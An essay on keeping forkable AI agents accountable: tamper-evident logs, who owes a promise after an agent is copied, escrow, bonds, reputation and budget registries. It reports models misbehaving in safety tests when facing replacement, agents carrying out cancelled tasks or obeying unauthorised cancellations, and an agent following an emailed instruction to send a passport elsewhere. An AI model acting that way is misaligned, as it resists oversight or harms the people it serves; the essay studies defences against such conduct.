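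Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the certificates were in the public logs, but the company learned of them only in September 2025, when others reported them. Cloudflare runs its own logs and sells monitoring to customers, but its system did not raise alerts for IP addresses, its filters could not handle the number of legitimate certificates, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because of the noise.

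Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse and called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this service, unlike browsers, accept certificates that are not in any log. The company has since extended its monitoring. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* again reports a noise problem, caused mainly by certificates that the company renews for customers. An agent that logs every tool call will also produce a lot of noise, and a duplicate payment can go unnoticed on the ledger for months if nobody has written a rule to detect it.

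### Logs designed for agents

*The Agent Record* and Dembowski's protocol, like Beyer's architecture, are individual IETF drafts, not standards. Dembowski's draft expires on 22 October 2026 unless someone renews it.

*The Agent Record* gives each agent its own log, with both a hash chain and a Merkle tree. Its most useful contribution is a set of four verdicts for anyone who checks a record:

- "Witnessed" means that all proofs are valid and that a witness whose key the checker already knew has confirmed continuity.
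- "Consistent-unwitnessed" means that the proofs are valid under an operator's key that the checker already knew, but no such witness has confirmed them.
- "Unanchored" means that the proofs are valid but all the keys came with the record.
- "Diverged" means that a proof failed, a key did not match or a witness refused the head.

An unanchored record proves very little, because a forger can invent a history, sign it with a newly generated key and send both. Reviewers found that the project's own checking software was vulnerable to this forgery because it trusted keys from the record it was checking. A later self-audit found that the software would also accept forged proofs for trees with more than about four billion entries, because it divided large numbers incorrectly. The project's registry serves more than 600 agents, but nobody has yet built an independent version of the checker from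 the draft.

The draft also lets an agent record a hash of its memory, called a seal. When the agent restarts, it can use the seal to check whether its memory has changed. A seal can't distinguish between two copies with the same memory, because both would match. But it can expose a rollback if the agent checks its memory against the latest seal, since rolled-back memory could still match an older one.

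Dembowski's protocol focuses on whether an agent followed its rules. A separate component checks each action first, and if the rules forbid it, the component writes a signed refusal to the log before stopping the agent. Allowed actions are recorded less reliably, because the system prepares a record beforehand but signs and stores it only after the action. If the system crashes after a payment but before storing the record, the log omits the payment, which is how restored agents come to pay twice. Dembowski acknowledges that anyone with the signing key and access to the log file can rewrite the whole chain, and suggests publishing hashes elsewhere or having a second service sign each record.

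Only Zhang provides measurements. On a desktop computer, the kernel took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record an observation and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and handled around 400 actions per second. These delays are short for an agent whose language model may take seconds to respond. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and took 19 milliseconds to produce. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the software loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry. The short proof for a million entries is correct in theory, but this version can't practically build a ledger that large.

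Zhang tested the protection by editing one of five entries directly in the database, and the proof against the original root failed, as expected. But an administrator could stop the kernel, change the database and build a new tree, an attack Zhang excludes. The kernel can export signed heads for others to keep, but the system does not yet publish them. Until it does, the log protects a computer's owner from their agents, but other people have no protection if the owner rewrites it.

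### False entries, missing entries and collusion

A ledger preserves an entry whether or not it is true. If the agent records a $600 payment that it never made, every hash and proof will still be valid. *arcaeon-ledger* calls a logged hallucination "still a hallucination with a checksum". Zhang's kernel likewise records what an agent claims to have done, and it checks the format of the claim but not whether the files it refers to exist. To check whether an entry is true, the auditor needs a second source, such as the bank's statement.

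A ledger can't expose an action that was never recorded. In Zhang's system, the agent carries out a command itself and reports the result afterwards, so the ledger stays consistent even if the agent acts without reporting. The kernel also doesn't record attempts it rejects, so the ledger won't show an agent repeatedly trying to reach files it has no right to open. Dembowski records these refusals, which seems better for an investigation.

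Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because browsers reject certificates that are not logged. A bank could similarly require an inclusion proof with each payment order. Actions like sending an email or editing a file have no such check, so the company would have to route all the agent's tools through the program that keeps the log.

The log's operator may also be dishonest. If the operator issues a receipt and then leaves out the entry, the agent can use the receipt as evidence of the omission, but an agent that was refused a receipt has no such evidence. Rewriting past entries is harder because the witnesses have to cooperate, though five witnesses that belong to one company offer little more protection than one. If every witness does cooperate, only someone who kept an old head can detect the change, because the rewritten tree would fail a consistency check against that head.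 *The Agent Record* suggests that this check would defeat even a conspiracy of all witnesses, but a newcomer has no old head to check against and would see a new ledger countersigned by every witness.

In a dispute, a witnessed ledger can establish that an entry existed by a certain time, was signed with a certain key and has not been changed since. This defeats a supplier who invents an order and backdates it, because the witnessed time would be later than the claimed date. A signature does not show who used the key, which could be either of two copies of an agent or a thief. *The Agent Record* requires each log to record who or what holds the key, such as the agent, its platform or a hardware device, so that a court or auditor can judge how far to trust the signature.

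### A witnessed log or a blockchain

A blockchain is also an append-only ledger, but a group of computers agrees on each addition by following a common procedure. In a witnessed log, a single operator decides the order of entries and the witnesses check it.

| | Witnessed log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the order of entries | One operator | The participating computers together |
| Two conflicting continuations | Witnesses refuse one, or someone finds both later | The network settles on one |
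| Who could rewrite the past unnoticed | The operator and the witnesses, except to people who kept an old head | A large enough share of the participants, with the same exception |
| Main cost | Finding independent witnesses | Running the network or paying its fees |

Zhang objects that Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain for organisations that know each other, needs several networked computers to solve a problem that one person has on one machine. Speed is a lesser difference, and it favours Fabric. Zhang cites more than 3,500 transactions per second for Fabric, compared with 400 for Zhang's own kernel. A shared blockchain makes more sense for a company and its supplier, who do not trust each other, but two or three witnesses that both sides accept would also work.

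Many designs combine the two. In *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025), agents sign their log entries, collect them in batches and put only a hash of each batch on a blockchain, because writing every action there would be slow and expensive. The blockchain then provides a record that is hard to tamper with. The proposal is a sketch without measurements, and it has the usual gap that someone can still change a batch until its hash reaches the blockchain. Two copies of an agent could also submit different batches that continue the same history. The blockchain would record both, and somebody would have to notice the conflict.

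### Erasure and the duty to keep logs

An agent's log is likely to contain personal data, such as the name and phone number of the supplier's contact. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often demand that an organisation delete such data. If the company deletes the entry, anyone who checks the full ledger will find that it no longer matches the root.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. In them, the Board generally advises organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. An organisation can't excuse breaching those principles by saying the technology makes deletion impossible. The same reasoning seems to apply to a witnessed log that the company has designed never to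 delete anything.

A common reply is to keep the personal data in an ordinary database and put only its hash on the ledger. The company can then delete the data, and the tree remains valid. But a hash protects guessable data poorly. For example, there are few enough phone numbers that a computer can hash them all and find the match. The company should add a long random number to the data before hashing it and keep that number in the database too. Once it deletes both, nobody can practically test a guess against the hash. Even so, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that no copy of the number survives.

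Zhang suggests another method, which the kernel does not yet support. The log would encrypt each person's entries with a separate key, and the tree would contain hashes of the encrypted text. Destroying a person's key would make their entries unreadable without changing the tree.

With either method, deletion is harder when agents can be copied. A forked copy or an old checkpoint may still contain the phone number, the random number or the key, and restoring the checkpoint would bring back whatever it contains. The company needs its lineage records to find every copy that inherited the data.

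EU law also requires some logs. According to Zhang's summary of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically (Article 12) and must permit human oversight (Article 14), and organisations must keep the logs for at least six months (Article 19). Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As Zhang describes them, the articles do not require hash chains or witnesses, so an ordinary log could satisfy them. An agent that only buys parts would probably not count as high-risk.

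Zhang argues that these duties may give an organisation a legal basis to refuse an erasure request. That is plausible while the duty lasts, but a six-month minimum is a weak argument for keeping someone's data permanently. A company could instead start a new ledger every few months, carry over the balances and open promises, and delete the old one once no law or dispute requires it. The witnesses would keep only the signed roots, which contain no names or phone numbers.

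## Who owes a promise after the agent that made it forks

A witnessed ledger can show that the purchasing agent promised the supplier $600 and that nobody has changed the entry since, but it can't determine who has to pay once the agent has two copies. The company and the supplier need a rule for that, and the rule depends on what a promise consists of.

### The parts of a commitment

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which programs act for different parties, had a formal description of promises long before language-model agents existed. The computer scientist Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation between three agents and a condition:

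```
C( debtor, creditor, context, condition )
```

The debtor promises the creditor that it will bring about the condition. The context is the group they both belong to, such as a marketplace, which settles their disputes. Whether the condition holds is a fact about the world, so a $600 debt to a supplier ends when the supplier has the money, even if a copy of the agent still has the debt in its memory.

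The later notation in Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, separates the event that triggers the duty from the promised result:

```
C( debtor, creditor, trigger, result )
C( purchasing agent, supplier, parts delivered, $600 paid )
```

The agent's commitment to pay is conditional until the supplier delivers the parts. Delivery "detaches" the commitment, meaning the agent now owes the money unconditionally. In the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes, the commitment is satisfied when the agent pays and expires if the supplier never delivers. It terminates if the supplier gives up the claim or the agent cancels before delivery. If the agent cancels after delivery, it has violated the commitment.

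Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | The debtor |
| Discharge | The promised condition comes true | Whoever brings it about |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws, within the group's rules | The debtor |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything | The creditor or the context |
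| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the context |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context |

Delegating a debt replaces one debtor with another, while a fork leaves two agents where the record has one. In delegation, the new debtor has to accept the debt, so the original debtor can't push it onto an unwilling stranger. This safeguard loses its value when the new debtor is a fresh copy, which has the same instructions as its parent and will probably accept whatever the parent proposes.

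### The promise as a ledger entry

A usable entry needs a few more fields. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each commitment an identifier, which distinguishes it from others running at the same time, and a version number, which shows which terms the parties proposed or agreed. With invented details, the purchasing agent's promise could look like this:

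```
commitment       P-17, version 1
debtor           7c1e (purchasing agent), acting for the company
creditor         the supplier
trigger          parts delivered (happened on 3 March)
result           $600 in the supplier's account by 17 March
state            detached
if debtor forks  ...
```

The last line is added for agents that can fork. The company and the supplier should fill it in when the agent makes the promise, because after a fork the debtor's side would choose whichever rule suits it best.

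### Four rules for a forked debtor

Suppose the company forks 7c1e into a94f and 03d8 after the delivery. In the last column of the table, the company then moves the whole $900 to 03d8 and leaves a94f with nothing.

| Rule | Debtor after the fork | Most the supplier can collect | If a94f has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy owes the whole | a94f and 03d8, separately | $1,200 | $600 |
| All owe jointly | a94f and 03d8, together | $600 | $600 |
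| One named heir owes | a94f | $600 | Nothing |
| The principal owes | The company | $600 | $600 |

#### Every copy owes the whole

This rule is absurd for payments. If the company used E2B to make 100 forks, the original and its copies would together owe $60,600 for $600 worth of parts. The supplier would profit from every fork, so it could offer a discount on parallel orders to encourage the customer to copy its agent.

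The rule that both copies inherit a promise works well for promises not to do something. Suppose the purchasing agent also promised not to show the supplier's price list to competitors. After the fork, both copies have the prices in memory, and either could leak them. If only one copy inherited the promise, the company could use the other to pass the list on. If both inherit it, the supplier gets the confidentiality it bargained for and nothing extra. One agent may therefore need different succession rules for different promises.

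#### All copies owe jointly

The supplier can demand the full $600 from either copy, and one payment frees both. This resembles joint and several liability between people. One of the simulated markets in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* gave a lineage a single shared duty of this kind.

This protects the supplier from a copy that has no money without giving the supplier a windfall, but the copies have to coordinate. Otherwise both may pay, as in the original example, or each may leave the payment to the other. To prevent this, a copy must claim the debt in a shared record before it pays, a remedy similar to Khan's repair for approvals. If that copy then crashes, the other should ask the bank whether the payment went through before taking over.

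A company could still escape its debts by moving its money to a new agent loaded from the configuration, since that agent is outside the lineage and inherits nothing. The rule also causes trouble when a company sells a copy. If another firm buys 03d8, it gets an agent that owes $600 for parts the firm never received. Anyone buying a used agent would have to search the ledger for old debts, much as a house buyer checks for a mortgage.

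#### One named heir owes

Under this rule, the fork record names one copy, here a94f, to inherit the debt. Only a94f has a reason to pay, so the two copies don't have to coordinate. The other copy, 03d8, starts without obligations.

This rule is also the easiest to abuse. The company could make a94f the heir, give all the money to 03d8 and delete a94f. The supplier would then have a documented claim against an agent that no longer exists. The company could avoid ever paying for parts by repeating this every month.

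Two repairs look practical. One is to require the supplier's consent to the heir, as contract law generally does before a new debtor replaces an old one. The other is to have the ledger reject a fork record unless the heir receives enough money to cover its debts, in this case $600 of the $900. A third possibility is to keep the parent liable as a backup, as in Singh's later work, where the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible" after a delegation. That works only while the parent exists and has money, and an operator can delete a parent as easily as a copy.

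#### The principal or the lineage owes

If the company is the debtor, a fork doesn't change what is owed or who owes it, because the copies only carry out the promise on the company's behalf. Singh allowed for this by treating named groups as agents in their own right, whose identity stays the same as members come and go. "The company's purchasing agents" could therefore remain one debtor whether the group had two members or two hundred.

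The supplier is safe as long as the company is solvent and accepts that the agent was its own. A dishonest company could run the agent through a subsidiary with no assets. It could also claim that the agent exceeded its authority, which is a question for contract law.

A lineage with no company behind it can meaningfully owe a debt only if it has property that creditors can reach. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation, run by AIs, that would own property and make contracts in its own name. The corporation would act only through a secure digital certificate, so it would still owe its debts however many copies worked for it.

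For debts of money, the principal seems the best default debtor. The supplier then doesn't have to track the buyer's forks, and the company gains nothing by moving money between copies. A joint debt is a reasonable substitute where the agents themselves hold the funds.

### When the creditor forks

The supplier may use an agent too. If its sales agent forks, both copies have the $600 claim in memory and both may send a reminder. The buyer overpays by $600 if it pays both, and if it pays only the first to send a reminder, it may be paying a copy that a thief controls.

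The ledger entry above avoids most of this because the promised result is money in the supplier's account, and a payment there discharges the debt whichever copy asked for it. A copy that wants the money sent elsewhere would need an assignment signed by the supplier itself. Reminders are harmless, so any copy may send them. Giving up the claim is more serious, because one copy might waive the $600 while the other is still demanding it.

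Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied cancellations where the creditors were people. Under their rule, only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the operator's policy, can release an agent from a promise. Seniority alone doesn't give someone this power, so a manager can't cancel a promise the agent made to an employee unless the policy allows it.

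Six models were tested in scripted company chats. In each chat, the agent promised an employee to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda was final, and then someone cancelled. With no written policy, the larger models gave up promises too easily. When a colleague without authority cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the task in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite fault. When the employee who had asked for the task cancelled it directly, the model still carried it out in 69% of runs, typically a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation.

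A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a task largely corrected the larger models' behaviour, but not the small model's. Keeping a ledger of their own promises stopped agents from carrying out cancelled tasks in four of the five models tested with one. Combined with the policy, the ledger raised gpt-6-luna's rate of fully correct behaviour from 49% to 83%.

The test covered small office tasks and no forks, but the result is relevant to copies. A model that loses track of a cancellation in its own conversation can't know about one that only another copy received. If each copy keeps its own ledger, a release recorded by one won't reach the other, so the copies need to share a ledger. The rule about authority is also incomplete when the creditor is an agent with copies, because each copy appears to be the creditor. The supplier would have to state which copies may release a debtor, or reserve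 that power for a person.

### A promise to preserve models

In November 2025 Anthropic made a public promise whose creditor is hard to name. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it undertook to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. In Singh's notation:

```
C( Anthropic, ?, model publicly released, weights preserved )
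```

Anthropic gave several reasons for its promise, and they suggest different parties to whom it might be owed. Some users value a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Some models had misbehaved in safety tests when they faced replacement, so the public has an interest in reassuring models. Anthropic also considered it possible, though uncertain, that models have morally relevant preferences of their own.

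Singh's definition helps a little because the creditor need not be the one who benefits. His example is a view of obligation in Japanese society, under which people repay a debt to their parents by caring for their own children. Similarly, a model could benefit from a promise that Anthropic made to the public. The distinction affects who can release Anthropic from the promise. If the public is the creditor, a model can't waive the promise by saying that it doesn't mind deletion.

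If the model is the creditor, someone has to decide who speaks for it. Very many instances run on the same weights, and they may answer differently depending on their instructions and conversations. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. An interview includes only some instances, and no accepted rule gives those instances authority to speak for the rest.

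Keeping a promise to preserve a model's weights is much simpler than identifying who it is owed to. One stored file is enough for every instance that ever ran on those weights, whereas one $600 payment can't satisfy two suppliers. But the file contains only the model, so the promise doesn't cover the notes and unfinished work an agent has accumulated over months.

Nobody paid Anthropic for this promise, so it is probably not an enforceable contract, and it is backed mainly by the company's reputation. Promises between strangers often need firmer backing than reputation.

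### Escrow and machine-checked contracts

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the debtor has done the work. If the company had placed $600 in escrow when it ordered the parts, forking the agent would have copied its record of the deposit but not the money. Someone still has to decide when to release the money.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) replace that person with a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent works inside an "Airlock", where its only connection to the outside world is the contract's tools. The Airlock runs a tool call only if the agent supplies a correct proof that the call cannot break the contract, however the outside world responds. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a proof is easy to check even when it was hard to find.

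In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. Bookings may cost at most €2,000 including fees, every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

1. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. No rating exists yet, so no valid proof exists either, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agreed rating model then gives the hotel a 5.
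2. The agent finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for €900. The proof has to show that the booking meets all the contract's conditions, including the minimum rating and the €2,000 limit.
3. An email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the call.
4. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves both facts. The Airlock pays the agency €300 without asking the family.

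If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment while it runs, even if the agent is hostile. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The description of each tool covers everything that can happen when the agent uses it.
- The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own automatic steps keep it there.
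- The Airlock runs as specified.

The second is the most demanding in practice. If a hotel adds a charge that the tool's description leaves out, the agent can supply a valid proof and still exceed the budget. The contract can also be wrong. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can buy a useless trip. The researchers have not measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough or what the system costs to run.

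The paper covers one agent under one contract, but its design would handle some forks well. Suppose both copies of the purchasing agent work inside one Airlock with a budget of $900, and each tries to pay $600. Each proof refers to a recorded state of the contract, and the Airlock rejects any proof that refers to a state from before the latest tool call. Once the first copy has paid, any payment request the second copy had already prepared is out of date. A new request would need a proof that $600 fits within the remaining $300, and no such proof exists.

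Copying the whole Airlock would defeat this. The parties check its software by remote attestation, and two identical Airlocks can both pass that check. Each would then count only its own payments, so the bank would have to enforce the overall limit.

### Bonds for damage

Escrow pays the agent's side for finished work. A bond is a deposit that pays the customer if the agent causes damage. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, designed a bond system that runs on a blockchain. Their main example is an agent that deletes too many rows from a database:

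1. Before the agent starts, its operator registers the permitted action, the part of the database it covers, a way to restore deleted rows, a formula for compensation and a maximum payout. The operator also locks up a bond.
2. The agent acts, and a signed receipt records the database before and after.
3. If the agent deletes too much, a recovery program restores what it can. A second receipt records what is still missing.
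4. The customer claims compensation. If the receipts are reliable and complete enough to calculate the amount, the system pays unless someone disputes the claim within a set period. Unclear cases go to arbitrators.

In a simulated test, the bonds reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8%, with a margin of 12.6 percentage points, compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted recovery. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout formula achieved exactly the same reduction, so the benefit came from having money available for compensation, not from the blockchain. The blockchain does prevent the operator from keeping the money by refusing to cooperate.

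False claims are a weakness because the system relies on outsiders to dispute them. A challenger who wins takes the claimant's deposit, and one who loses forfeits their own. If *p* is the probability that the claim is false, a challenge is worthwhile when:

```
p × claimant's deposit − (1 − p) × challenger's deposit − cost of checking > 0
```

If each side deposits $100 and checking a claim costs $5, a challenger has to be more than 52.5% sure that the claim is false to expect a gain. With deposits of $10, the threshold rises to 75%, so small false claims are more likely to go undisputed. In a simulation with inflated claims and no challengers, losses were about five times as high as in the ordinary case.

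A bond can also run short when copied agents fail together. Bindschaedler and colleagues set a bond at ten times the maximum payout for one claim, which covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Independent agents would rarely fail together in such numbers, but copies share their instructions and faults, so a hundred forks could make the same mistake at once. The operator should therefore size the bond for the number of copies it may start.

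The system also excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers. If the purchasing agent pays twice and the supplier can't or won't return the second $600, the bond may not cover the loss.

### Reputation and cheap identities

An agent that breaks its promises may lose future business, and for small debts that threat costs less than escrow. The threat works only if the bad record stays with the agent. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when people can change their online names for free. In its model, strangers meet repeatedly in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Cheats can return under new names, so nobody can tell them from honest newcomers.

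If everyone trusted newcomers, agents would always gain by cheating and then changing names. In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick describe a stable arrangement they call paying dues, in which newcomers are treated badly until they have built up a record. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again. Honest newcomers go through it too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick also prove that, in their model, no other stable arrangement does substantially better while names are free.

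Suppose a trusted purchasing agent saves its company $50 a month through better credit terms, and a new agent needs six months to earn the same trust. Abandoning the old agent's name then costs the company about $300, which is not enough to deter it from cheating a supplier out of $600. Suppliers could make cheating unprofitable by also requiring a deposit of more than $300, which the company would forfeit if it cheated.

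An entry fee would deter cheating in the same way, but honest newcomers would never get it back, and a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor beginners. A refundable bond would be returned to honest newcomers, though it would still tie up their money. Friedman and Resnick also propose that a trusted issuer give each person one free name that they can never replace, using cryptography that keeps even the issuer from linking the name to the person. This is harder for agents because an operator can create any number of them, so the issuer would have to count the people or companies behind them.

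Forking, unlike a change of name, lets several agents show the same good record at once. Suppose that record is worth $2,000 in future business. This is enough to deter a single agent from cheating a supplier out of $600. But if the company that runs the agent makes four copies and each cheats a different supplier on the same day, the company gains $2,400 and loses a record worth $2,000. To prevent this, suppliers would have to limit the total credit they give to the agent and all its copies, which requires sharing information about what they already owe.

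Recording faults against the lineage also stops a company from deleting the copy that cheated and continuing with a copy that has a clean record. But it penalizes an honest branch for a fault that arose in another branch after the fork. That seems acceptable when one company runs both branches, because the company chose to fork the agent and can supervise the copies. It is less fair to a firm that bought its copy before the fault occurred.

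### Reserving the money before accepting

A company can also prevent its agents from making promises it can't afford. Eberhardt and Habiba propose that every acceptance pass through a gateway, a program that the company runs outside its agents. Before sending an acceptance, the gateway checks the budget and reserves the most that the deal could cost. It does both in a single operation, so two copies can't both rely on the same funds.

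In their example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption and has 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED) to spend. Its agent accepts 120 rooms at AED 600 from one hotel, and the gateway reserves AED 72,000. The hotel's gateway then either confirms and allocates the rooms or closes the offer. Each version of an offer can have only one of these outcomes. Another 100 rooms at AED 580 from a second hotel take AED 58,000. The remaining AED 70,000 is enough for 80 rooms at AED 650 from a third hotel.

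If the first hotel doesn't reply by the deadline, the airline must keep the AED 72,000 in reserve until it learns the outcome, because the hotel may have confirmed in a message that hasn't arrived. Finding out could take a long time if the hotel's systems fail. If the airline released the money earlier, the agent could spend it on another hotel and leave the airline with two bills.

Eberhardt and Habiba explored every state that a simplified model with two deals could reach, up to 576 in one configuration, and found no violation of their rules. When they removed the budget check, the airline could overspend, and when they released the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. Nobody has built the gateways yet, and the safety argument assumes that every program able to spend the money goes through them.

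The rules stop two copies from both accepting the same version of an offer, because the gateway recognises the repeat, but they don't stop the copies from accepting different versions. The hotel first asked AED 640 per room and later AED 600. If one copy accepted the first version and another the second, the two reservations would come to AED 148,800, which is within the budget. If the hotel had enough free rooms, it could confirm both, and the airline would have 240 rooms instead of 120. To prevent this, the gateways would also need a rule that only one version of a deal can succeed.

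### When an agent's message binds its principal

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, applies where the parties have agreed to deal electronically. Under the act, "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract with each other for their users even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise protects contracts that electronic agents help form, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

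The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under it, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action a message counts as. Without such an agreement, the message counts as the action of the person who uses the system to send it.

The company therefore owes the promise under both sets of rules, whichever copy sent the message. This matches the rule that the principal owes. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law doesn't generally recognise an agent as a legal person that can be liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be.

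A copied key can cause a dispute. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a signature counts as a company's only if it was the company's act, which either side can use any kind of evidence to prove or disprove. If a thief runs a copy of the company's purchasing agent, the valid signature is evidence for the supplier, but it isn't conclusive. A complete register of the company's own copies would be useful evidence for the company.

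#### Two copies accept incompatible deals

Suppose the company needs one lot of parts. The first copy of its agent accepts a supplier's offer at $600, and a minute later the second copy accepts a rival's offer at $580. Both suppliers dealt with an agent the company had put in place to buy parts, and neither knew about the other. The company probably has two valid contracts totaling $1,180, despite its $900 budget. An internal limit generally doesn't protect a company from a supplier who had no reason to know about it. If the company refuses one delivery, it may owe that supplier compensation, which could be less than the full price if the supplier can sell the parts to someone else.

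The outcome may differ if the rival knew that something was wrong. Under the Model Law, a party can't rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. This might cover an order for 10,000 times the usual quantity, but not an ordinary second order to a different supplier, who would see nothing unusual. A spending token that shows the $900 limit wouldn't help much either, since $580 is within the limit and the token doesn't show what the other copy has spent.

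Copies of a sales agent can make promises that the supplier cannot keep. If two copies each sell the last pallet of parts, both buyers may have valid contracts, but only one can get the pallet. The other would normally have a claim for compensation.

The company and its suppliers can prevent many of these disputes by signing a framework contract before their agents start trading. The contract could provide that an order counts only if the company's gateway has signed it, the kind of agreed procedure the Model Law allows. An acceptance signed only with a copied agent key would then create no debt, as long as the copies could not access the gateway's own key.

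## Registries that stop copying from multiplying rights

A gateway can stop copied agents from taking on new debts, but the company also has to control the rights its agent had before the fork. An entitlement is a right or permission an agent holds, such as a budget, a licence or a vote. An entitlement registry is the authoritative record of who holds each entitlement and how much of it is left.

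### What copying does to different rights

| Kind of entitlement | Examples | Effect of copying the agent | What the registry has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareable | Reading a public file | None | Nothing |
| Runs out with use | Budgets, quotas, single-use approvals | Each copy may use the full amount | Count or divide |
| Belongs to a named holder | Software licences, access to customer data | It becomes unclear whether the copy is the holder | List who may use it |
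| One per head | Votes, free trials, welfare payments | Each copy may claim its own | Define what counts as a head |

A right can belong to several kinds at once. Anyone may read a public price list, but a hundred copies of an agent downloading it every second can overload the server. If the server's owner then limits each visitor to 1,000 requests a day, reading the list uses up a quota. The quota is also a right per head, so the owner has to decide whether the hundred copies count as one visitor or a hundred.

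### The conservation rule

For rights that run out, the registry enforces one condition at every fork:

```
what the parent keeps + what the copies receive ≤ what the parent held
```

Suppose the company forks its purchasing agent, 7c1e, into a94f and 03d8 while the agent still has its $900 budget:

1. **Request.** The company asks the registry to give $600 to a94f and $300 to 03d8. The request has its own number, so if it arrives twice, the registry returns the first result instead of dividing the money again.
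2. **Lock.** The registry freezes the $900, and any payment by 7c1e has to wait.
3. **Split.** The registry checks that neither amount is negative and that $600, $300 and the $0 left for the parent add up to no more than $900.
4. **Record.** In a single operation, the registry enters $600 under a94f's key and $300 under 03d8's key, and sets the balance of 7c1e to zero.
5. **Release.** The registry lifts the lock, and both copies can spend their shares.

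The parent holds the $900 until the fourth step is complete, and the copies hold it afterwards. Even if the registry crashes, the parent and the copies can never both spend the money.

The first copy can now pay the supplier. The second copy may still have the old $900 figure in memory, but if it tries to pay the same $600, the registry refuses because 03d8 has only $300. However, the registry would let 03d8 send the supplier $300 that the company doesn't owe, because the conservation rule limits total spending but doesn't check whether a payment is correct.

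Without the third step's check for negative amounts, a parent could increase its own balance by giving a child a negative amount. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for agents in which an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $900 could have given a child minus $300 and ended up with $1,200. The next version fixed this.

#### Budgets that a program can't copy

Agents already overrun their budgets. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 software projects. The cases come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common the problem is. In 11 of them, a parent agent divided work among several helpers that drew on the same budget at the same time.

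Khan's remedy uses Rust, a programming language that can treat a budget as an object a program may hand over but not duplicate. Code that gives the budget to a helper and then spends from it again doesn't compile. In a test of the race between helpers, an ordinary version without a proper lock overspent in all 30 runs. The Rust version never overspent, but neither did an ordinary counter with a proper lock. Rust's advantage is therefore that it doesn't rely on the programmer to remember the lock.

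This protection works only inside the program. An E2B fork copies the budget object along with everything else in the sandbox, so the balance has to be kept outside the sandbox.

#### Costs that nobody knows in advance

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. In the paper's framework, an agent that delegates work also delegates part of its budget, and the total of these parts must not exceed the original budget.

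Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research tasks with three agents each and found no violations of the conservation rule. In one task, the budgets added up correctly, but an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the pieces of text that model providers bill for) had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The monitor can only check between calls to the model, because the final token count arrives after each call.

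To prevent this, the registry has to reserve the maximum cost beforehand, as the gateway proposed by Eberhardt and Habiba does. Concordat limits the length of the model's next response to the tokens that remain. Khan reserves an estimate in dollars, which ties up money because the default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost. A firm that spends $500 a day would have to reserve about $3,000. Counting tokens with the provider's own tool brings the estimate close to the real cost but adds one to two seconds to each call. Reserving the right amount is easier when the purchasing agent buys parts, because it knows the price before it pays.

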